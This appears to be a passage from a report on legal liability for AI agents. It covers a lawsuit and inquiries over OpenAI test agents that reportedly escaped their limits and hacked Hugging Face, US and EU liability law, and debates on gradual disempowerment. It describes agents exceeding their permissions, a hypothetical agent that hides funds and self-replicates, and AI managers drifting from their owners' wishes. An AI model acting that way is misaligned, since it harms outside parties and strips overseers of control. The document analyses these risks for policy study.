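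LASST brought these claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The law covers unlawful and unfair business practices in general, so the group doesn't need to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's argument that "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is itself unfair. This argument turns the economic concept of an externality into a legal claim. OpenAI saved itself trouble by running the test as it did, and Hugging Face bore part of the resulting harm.

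The hardest part to prove may be that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, made this point about hacking law in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI discovered the break-in a week after it happened. LASST alleges that employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which roughly means they strongly suspected the truth and avoided finding out. LASST's best evidence is probably the decision to resume testing on July 7, which shows that some staff knew the agents could get past their limits. But a court may want proof that they expected the agents to enter another company's systems.

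LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue, since the agents didn't attack it. It says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident.

The group is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents, and from engaging in unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hoped this would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. An order that covered only "knowing" access might not have prevented the July attack, if OpenAI is right that it didn't know. The ban on unfair practices could matter more, because a judge could apply it to how OpenAI runs its tests.

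OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage, and news outlets have reported no ruling.

### The government inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, so the investigation covers more than the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that several companies had by then disclosed cases in which their agents went beyond instructions and hacked outside websites.

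On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands, each over 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials and privacy policies, which suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data, so a misleading claim about safety might be easier for the FTC to pursue than the break-in itself. On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

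Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a coalition of state attorneys general and separate inquiries by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has requested the most drastic remedy. On September 28, he asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. That would go well beyond LASST's request and give OpenAI's rivals a large advantage unless they also had to stop.

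Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hawley called it reckless that OpenAI continued testing after it had detected the agents' behavior. His criticism is about managers' decisions, which Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information.

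## Liability laws for what an AI system does

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack rely on laws that mostly predate AI agents. In a more typical case, a customer will lose money because a company's AI system made a mistake. A hypothetical example shows what legal remedies she would have.

Brackley, a mortgage lender, uses an AI agent called Teller to deal with applicants. Tilbury, the imaginary maker of Clerk, also makes Teller. In March, Teller tells an applicant, Ana, that Brackley has approved her loan and that she can safely pay the deposit on a house. Two days later, it confuses her with a bankrupt woman of the same name and rejects her. Nobody at Brackley checks the decision, and Ana loses the house and her $9,000 deposit. Tilbury had planned to test Teller on applicants who share a name, but dropped the test to launch before its rival, Marsden.

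| Rule | Whom Ana could sue | What she must prove | Defense that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Brackley, Tilbury or both | A company that owed her a duty of care was careless and caused her loss | "Our rivals don't test for this either" |
| US product liability | Tilbury | A defect in Teller injured her or damaged her property | "We had no contract with her" |
| Employer's liability for staff | Brackley | An employee wronged her in the course of the job | "We trained our staff well" |
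| Liability for a chatbot's statements | Brackley | Teller misled her, Brackley was careless, and she reasonably relied on what Teller told her | "The chatbot answers for itself" |
| Supplier as the employer's agent | Tilbury, if this were a hiring case | Brackley delegated part of the decision, and the software put a protected group at a disadvantage | "We only supply a tool" |
| California's law on AI defenses | Brackley or Tilbury | Whatever the underlying claim requires | "The AI acted autonomously" |
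| EU product liability | Tilbury | A defect caused an injury, damage to property or a loss of data | "We were as careful as anyone" |

Ana's loss is entirely financial, and several of these rules cover financial losses poorly or not at all. Laws on lending and credit reports might also help her, but they apply only to that industry.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, Ana must show that Brackley or Tilbury owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her loss. The canceled test is good evidence that Tilbury was careless, especially if she can obtain the emails about beating Marsden.

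Tilbury might reply that Marsden skipped the same test. US courts consider what is normal in an industry, but they don't treat it as the final standard. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Competing companies therefore can't lower the legal standard just by all cutting the same safeguard.

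Ana's harder problem is showing that Tilbury owed her a duty of care. US courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2022, the California Supreme Court held that a lender owed a borrower no duty of care when it handled his request to change the terms of his loan. Ana could therefore lose even if she proved that Tilbury was careless.

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer even if she never dealt with it. When the design is at fault, courts in many US states ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Courts haven't resolved whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself bring product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, but the parties later settled.

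Product liability doesn't normally cover a lost deposit either. If Teller had worked for a pharmacy and wrongly refused to refill Ana's insulin prescription, and she had ended up in the hospital, she would have a much stronger case under both rules.

### When the employee is software

An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. If a human loan officer had carelessly told Ana that she could pay the deposit, she could sue Brackley without showing that its managers had done anything wrong.

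Courts can't simply apply this rule to Teller, because it makes an employer answer for an employee's legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. Ana must instead show that people at Brackley or Tilbury were careless in how they built, chose or supervised it. Extending the rule to Teller would make her task easier, because she would need to show only that it was less careful than a competent loan officer. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have argued for judging AI by objective standards of this kind, since it has no intentions for a court to examine.

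Extending employer liability to AI agents could also help companies, because the rule has exceptions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a 1995 case in which a California hospital was not liable for an employee who sexually assaulted a patient, because the assault was outside the scope of his job. A company whose agent hacked a stranger's computers might likewise argue that the hacking was outside the scope of the agent's work. The company can't use that exception if a court treats the agent as a tool, so treating agents as tools may be stricter on companies than treating them as employees.

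### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for a partial refund. The airline refused because another page on its website ruled out discounts after a trip.

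Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

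Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reasons. Rivers wrote that this argument implied the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", called it "a remarkable submission", and said the chatbot was just part of the website. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's legislators, quotes a news report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline rather than to Rivers.

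The case is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the tribunal rejected an unsupported assertion and its decisions don't bind other courts. But it's hard to think of a version of the argument that would have done much better.

Ana's best claim is probably the one Moffatt made. Teller told her she could pay the deposit, she believed it, and she lost $9,000. She might recover the deposit but probably not any profit she might have made on the house, because damages of this kind put people where they would have been without the false statement. Brackley might defend itself better than Air Canada did. The airline said its terms protected it but never gave Rivers a copy of them. If Brackley produced a contract in which no loan was final until an officer signed it, the court would have to decide whether Ana could still reasonably rely on Teller.

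### Workday and the supplier's share

Moffatt sued the company that used the software, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the supplier. He alleges that Workday's screening tools, which many employers use, discriminated against him as a job applicant because of his race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it merely supplied a tool that applied each employer's criteria. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the Mobley lawsuit to continue. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she held that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting candidates. "Agent" here is a legal term that refers to Workday, not its software.

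Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a law firm's commentary on the ruling, describes how Judge Lin distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which nobody delegates a decision. Mobley said he had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had reviewed his application. Lin also imagined a supplier that secretly programmed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Because the employers wouldn't know, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the supplier could be held liable as their agent.

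Air Canada and Workday both tried to shift responsibility for what their software did, Air Canada by describing it as more than a tool and Workday by describing it as only a tool. Neither succeeded, but Workday lost its argument at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. It can still win by showing that employers made the decisions.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Judge Lin broadened the supplier's potential liability in June 2026. She ruled that under California's employment law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not the employer is liable too. She also let applicants from other states use that law, because they allege that Workday runs the tools from its California headquarters.

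The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject broader classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, many applicants may be blaming the software for outcomes they would have had without it. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated. Lin will hear Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

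Ana can't use the ruling, because she wanted a loan and Teller's mistake wasn't discrimination. If she had applied for a job at Brackley and Teller had screened out a disproportionate share of older applicants, she could sue Tilbury without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed this kind of claim, which lawyers call disparate impact.

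### California's ban on blaming the AI

The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending themselves by saying that it "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators passed it even though, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses acknowledged, no defendant was known to have won a case with that defense. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as "narrow but targeted". A nonprofit has invoked it in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

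The legislator who wrote the bill gave competition as one reason for it, warning that harm would get worse "as the AI race becomes more competitive". According to the briefing, companies that expect to pay for harm caused by their carelessness have a financial reason to test their systems.

If Ana sues in California, neither company can argue in its defense that Teller acted by itself. But she gains no new claim, and she still has to prove that a company owed her a duty and was careless. Business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version lets defendants dispute what caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and blame someone else.

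Brackley could therefore blame Tilbury, and Tilbury could say that nobody could have predicted the mix-up. That argument can come very close to the one the law prohibits, so judges will have to distinguish "the AI did this on its own" from "no reasonable company would have expected the AI to do this". Tilbury would struggle to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable too, because it had planned a test for exactly that mistake.

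### Europe's new product rules and the proposal it dropped

The European Union's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. US courts have not settled that question. Under the directive, the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules cover products that go on sale or into service after December 9, 2026, according to a summary from the European Parliament.

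A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume what the victim can't prove, once she has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French guide to the rules, adds that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer, and that no contract term can remove its liability to the victim.

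None of this gets Ana her deposit back, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If the rejection had caused depression that a doctor certified, she might have a claim for the illness. ActuIA cites JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses themselves, which the directive wouldn't change.

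In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law for cases like Ana's, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on carelessness, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. Ana would still have had to prove the fault, but she could more easily have connected it to her rejection. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

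*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament over whether to bring back an AI liability law. Socialists and Greens were in favor. The center-right's Arba Kokalari said that Europe already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. She has identified a gap, because the product liability rules apply only to what a company sells or puts into service, and they compensate people, not businesses. A company in Hugging Face's position would get no compensation under them. Nothing in the debate suggests a new law is close.

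### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it. It divides duties between the deployer and the provider, the Act's term for a developer that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The Act classifies deciding whether a person is creditworthy as a high-risk use, so both companies would have duties toward applicants like Ana.

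| | Tilbury, as provider | Brackley, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, test for accuracy and write instructions | Appoint competent people to oversee Teller and assess its effect on applicants' rights |
| During use | Monitor Teller, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, keep records and stop using Teller if it appears dangerous |
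| Toward Ana | Design Teller so that people can oversee it | Tell her that it uses AI and, if she asks, explain the part Teller played |

If Brackley sold Teller under its own name or modified it substantially, it would take on the provider's duties. This rule makes it harder for a deployer to change a product and then blame the company that built it.

Regulators can fine either company for breaking these rules, but the fine doesn't go to Ana. If Teller had injured someone, a breach could help that person's claim, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements.

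The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Regulators' powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, did take effect on August 2. According to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the Commission began asking developers about their safety practices roughly three weeks later (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

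An EU code of practice also divides responsibility inside the companies that develop the most capable models. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies must decide who oversees serious risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could reduce the problem that OpenAI had in July, when the leaders who restarted its hacking test apparently didn't know what other staff had seen.

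### The person in the driver's seat

A human overseer can catch an AI system's mistakes but is also the easiest person to blame for them. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but a television show was streaming on her phone.

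Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, failed to supervise its operators and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation seems to be working. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. A few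 months earlier, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car absorbs a collision to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the company. The term fits the criminal case well, although Vasquez wasn't doing the job the operator was there to do. Uber wasn't fully protected, since it settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. It was competing with Waymo and others to develop driverless cars, but the investigators' findings about how it managed safety don't show that competition was the reason.

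Suppose Brackley had told an employee, Tom, to approve 400 of Teller's decisions in an eight-hour day. He would have 72 seconds for each, and he could easily miss the other woman's birth date in Ana's file. Brackley might call this human error, but it would still be liable to Ana, because an employer is liable for its employee's carelessness. Tom could lose his job, though, and if the inquiry ended with blaming him, Teller would keep confusing people with the same name.

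### A corporate form for AI agents

These rules assume that Ana can find out whose software rejected her. Suppose Teller had passed the identity check to a dozen temporary agents running on other companies' models, and the agents had all since disappeared. The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose a new kind of company for this situation.

One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only with that certificate. If an A-corp had carried out the check on Ana, the certificate would identify it, and its registration would identify its owners. She could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets, or sue the owners if they could reasonably have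 prevented the mistake.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding only an AI agent's owner liable isn't enough. The owner may be dead, abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a careful owner can't predict or check every decision the agent makes. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could hold only Walmart liable, it would give the employee no reason to stop.

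They expect an A-corp to respond to the threat of damages because its AI managers would need money and computing power to achieve their goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their assets and disappear, while careful ones would survive. This could work for agents that pursue long-term goals, but an agent that cared only about finishing today's loan applications would have little reason to worry about its A-corp going bankrupt next year. Competition might eventually remove A-corps run by such agents, but customers would bear the losses until then.

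Some agents might have no owner. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) notes that California knew whom to sue when it sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. But Lopez then imagines Lucy, an agent that moves money into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented an AI system like this, though Lopez argues that existing technology would allow it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems, but it wouldn't help if investigators couldn't connect Lucy to a company.

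A-corps wouldn't fully solve this problem either, because Lucy would have no reason to register voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, so they would require agents to register before getting access to things they need, such as computing power and US markets. That might leave few people willing to deal with Lucy, but it wouldn't compensate anyone Lucy had already harmed.

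A more immediate objection is that companies could use A-corps to shield themselves from liability. Tilbury might put Teller in an A-corp with $5,000 in the bank. Ana would win her case but collect only $5,000 of her $9,000, and to recover the rest she would have to prove separately that Tilbury was at fault. The briefing on California's law quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that legal personhood for AI could let those who profited from developing it "ultimately avoid liability". Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime.

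The proposal partly addresses this by keeping owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but Ana would then have to prove carelessness again. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring each A-corp to carry enough insurance for the harm it might cause, or by making its owners pay whatever it can't. Without such a rule, Tilbury would have a strong incentive to keep little money in its A-corp.

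### What liability does to an early release

Liability can slow a release by making a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders. It also applies to rivals, which gives them a reason to test longer too. In the earlier example of Tilbury and Marsden, doubling what an accident cost a firm was enough to make both wait. The EU's product rules extend liability to foreign manufacturers by letting victims sue the importer.

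In 1947, Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, suggested that a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the loss. Suppose the test that Tilbury canceled would have cost $60,000 and prevented 20 mistakes like Ana's that cost $9,000 each. Together the mistakes cost $180,000, more than the test, so skipping it was careless. If Tilbury had to compensate every victim, it would save $120,000 by running the test.

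Now suppose that launching before Marsden brings in an extra $200,000. Tilbury gains $260,000 by skipping the test and pays $180,000, so it skips the test even though it expects to compensate everyone. A court using Hand's formula should probably leave the $200,000 out of the burden, because that gain comes largely at Marsden's expense. Tilbury would then be careless, but it would still profit from skipping the test. If launching first is profitable enough, a company will treat damages as a cost of doing business unless a court adds a penalty to them.

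The type of liability also affects how widely a company releases a product. Under negligence, Tilbury pays nothing for the mistakes that remain after reasonable testing, so it has little reason to start with 20 lenders instead of 2,000. If it had to pay for every mistake, however careful it had been, it would have more reason to start with a small trial.

Companies can respond to these incentives only if they can roughly predict what courts will do. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning is accurate, though companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such statements. This uncertainty may make a cautious company wait. Lawsuits can also take years (Mobley sued in 2023 and still has no trial), so a company that needs money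 this year may reasonably ignore a judgment that could come in 2030 or never.

Many victims also never sue. Ana may not know that Teller confused her with someone else, and a lawyer may cost more than her deposit. If only one in ten of Teller's victims recovers their money, Tilbury expects to pay $18,000 and saves $42,000 by skipping the test, even if being first is worth nothing. Class actions can help because they let thousands of people with small losses share the cost of a lawsuit. The hearing in the Workday case matters so much to suppliers of AI because most applicants won't sue if they have to do it separately.

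Liability also fails when the harm is more than the company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. An extra $200 million in profit would make the release worthwhile for its shareholders. Compulsory insurance could correct some of this, if insurers would offer it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested charging companies extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would then pay for the largest risks while it could still afford to, though a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that hadn't happened.

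## The argument that competition itself is the driver

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a future in which competing companies automate themselves until humanity dies out, although no single company or AI system is mainly to blame. Liability law needs a person or company to hold responsible. If Critch is right, suing or replacing the worst offender wouldn't prevent the disaster.

### The production web

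*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives several versions of the story. In the first, technology companies sell "management assistants", software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions.

| What happens next | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|
| Companies let the software manage staff directly, and sometimes replace the chief executive | Companies that don't automate fall behind |
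| Mostly automated companies trade more and more with one another | They negotiate and deliver faster than companies run by people |
| Software and robots replace nearly all the workers, including the engineers who improve the software | They are cheaper, and the workers get generous retirement packages |
| The companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators little to audit | Banks run by people are too slow |
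| Directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content | Goods are cheap and plentiful, so there is no obvious harm to sue over |
| The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | People depend on the companies' well-defended facilities and can't shut them down |

Critch calls this network of companies the production web. Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible, but nobody chose that aim for the economy as a whole. The software learned whatever made companies productive in the early days, and competition rewarded the companies that relied most on the software.

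The early stages are easy to believe, since companies have always replaced slow and expensive methods with faster and cheaper ones. The last stage is much harder to believe, because the people who own these companies also need oxygen to survive.

### Different actors, same outcome

In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to avoid falling behind, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their rules too or fall behind, and this version, like the other two, ends in extinction.

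Critch calls what they have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when someone disturbs one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets to the restaurant.

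In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If Tilbury, the imaginary software company, refuses to let software replace its managers, it loses its customers to Marsden, and the market ends up about as automated as if Tilbury had agreed.

Critch advises readers not to treat competition itself as an agent. He gives two compatible explanations for the disaster. One is that many agents each played a part, which suggests giving all of them a strong preference against harming humanity. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control, which suggests reducing the pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

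The claim that replacing one actor changes nothing is more convincing in a market with many competitors, where any of them can fill the gap, than in one with only a few. In Gan's model of three AI labs, when one lab almost stopped its research, the other two slowed a little instead of making up the difference. Critch's argument therefore fits the thousands of companies that use AI better than the handful that develop the most capable models.

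### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied in the discussion below the post. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate and to invest heavily, but argued that if the software running a company truly serves the shareholders, it can produce as efficiently as any rival and then spend the profits as they wish. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as it had put into building factories, and it would have warned the board of the danger long before then.

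On this view, the production web is a story about disloyal AI. The systems in it know they could do much better for their owners, but they don't care. The remedy is alignment, which here means making each AI system do what its owner really wants.

Critch answered that the owners themselves could make an AI manager less loyal by asking it to go faster. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The board then finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to skip them. The AI may warn the directors that it will then make more decisions they dislike, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on.

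Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. He thought a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent was an AI that keeps the board happy day to day while moving steadily further from what the directors really want.

### What it costs to keep AI loyal

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about the meaning of "aligned", but also about how much a company or country loses by keeping its AI faithful to human interests. Christiano thought it would lose very little unless alignment turned out to be technically hard. Critch thought it would lose a lot by default, because companies and countries are bad at agreeing not to undercut one another.

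Suppose Tilbury's board meets its AI manager every week, Marsden's never does, and the companies are otherwise identical. If the meetings make Tilbury fall behind by 1% a year, it will still be 90% of Marsden's size after ten years, but if they make it fall behind by 20% a year, it will be only 11%. Tilbury can keep its meetings at the 1% rate, but at 20% its directors must give them up or lose most of the business.

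Christiano supported his estimate with the example of an investor who reinvests 95% of her income in an economy where the average is 99%. He reckoned that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is smaller, about 31%. Either way, she would be thousands of times richer than when she started, so spending a little more than others on human needs wouldn't ruin her.

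The example doesn't settle the dispute, because Critch's boards are giving up supervision rather than spending. Supervision becomes a greater disadvantage as the rest of the business speeds up. A two-day review adds little delay to a deal that takes a month, but it leaves a company far behind if rivals close a deal every minute.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. He argued that a few powerful states could force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would warn those states' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

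Real evidence bears on only parts of this argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing what OpenAI wanted, which supports Christiano's view that disloyal AI is a serious problem in its own right. But pricing programs that learn to keep prices high reveal a gap in his objection, because they serve their owners well while customers lose. Loyal AI protects the people it is loyal to, so anyone who owned no part of the automated companies would have to depend on the law or the owners' generosity.

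### Tools that become agents

An older dispute concerns the point in Critch's story where software that advises managers begins to manage. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that feared a powerful AI would pursue its goal at humanity's expense. Karnofsky argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. A "tool AI" would work out which action best served a goal, then explain the options to a person instead of acting on them. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

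In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that requiring a person to approve each step makes an AI system slower and more expensive, so businesses that let AI act will beat those that only ask it for advice. He also expected systems that act to become more capable, because they can choose what to try next and learn from the result.

Clerk, Tilbury's invoice-paying software, illustrates the economic argument. Suppose a customer receives 1,000 invoices a day. If Clerk only recommends payments and employees spend a minute checking each one, the checks take almost 17 hours a day, which is about two full-time jobs. If Marsden's product makes the payments itself, the customer saves those two salaries. Many businesses would accept a few mistaken payments to save that much.

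Gwern was right about the direction. By 2026, AI developers had moved from chatbots to systems that operate computers and write software with little supervision, and some companies let language models set prices. Google's sister company Waymo runs taxis that choose their own routes and drive themselves. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list more ordinary examples, such as fraud detection systems that freeze bank accounts and moderation software that removes posts, both without anyone reviewing each case.

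Tools have not disappeared, and competition doesn't always favor agents. During OpenAI's code red in December 2025, for example, Sam Altman delayed work on autonomous agents so the company could focus on improving ChatGPT. Competition mainly makes agents harder to refuse. It is only part of the reason they have spread, because a business with no rivals would still like to save on salaries.

Gwern and Karnofsky both wrote as if tools and agents were different kinds of system. In 2026 the same model can often be either, depending on the permissions its deployer gives it. Tilbury's $500 approval rule makes Clerk an agent for small bills and a tool for large ones. The choice between a tool and an agent has largely become a deployment decision, which a company can change in an afternoon.

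Keeping a person in charge may also protect people less than Karnofsky hoped. A rushed employee will approve most of what the software recommends, so the software in effect decides. Critch gives a more extreme case, in which two hostile countries each build a system to detect attacks. A false alarm starts a war whether the systems retaliate automatically or officials have public orders to retaliate whenever their system reports an attack.

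### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and government. They think these systems serve people partly because the systems depend on human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Voting and consumer choice may also lose force, and people who lose influence in one area can lose it in the others as a result. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to win public support for laws that favor more automation.

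No AI system has to rebel for people to lose power. Kulveit doubts that Christiano's kind of loyalty would prevent this, because a company's AI would serve the company and a government's AI would serve the government. He has argued in online discussions that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they supposedly direct. One of his examples is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name although the king has very little say in how the government spends it. People might likewise keep their votes and job titles after losing the power that went with them.

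The history of the monarchy also supplies an argument against him. English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Shareholders and ministers would have as much reason to resist, and they could ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing power.

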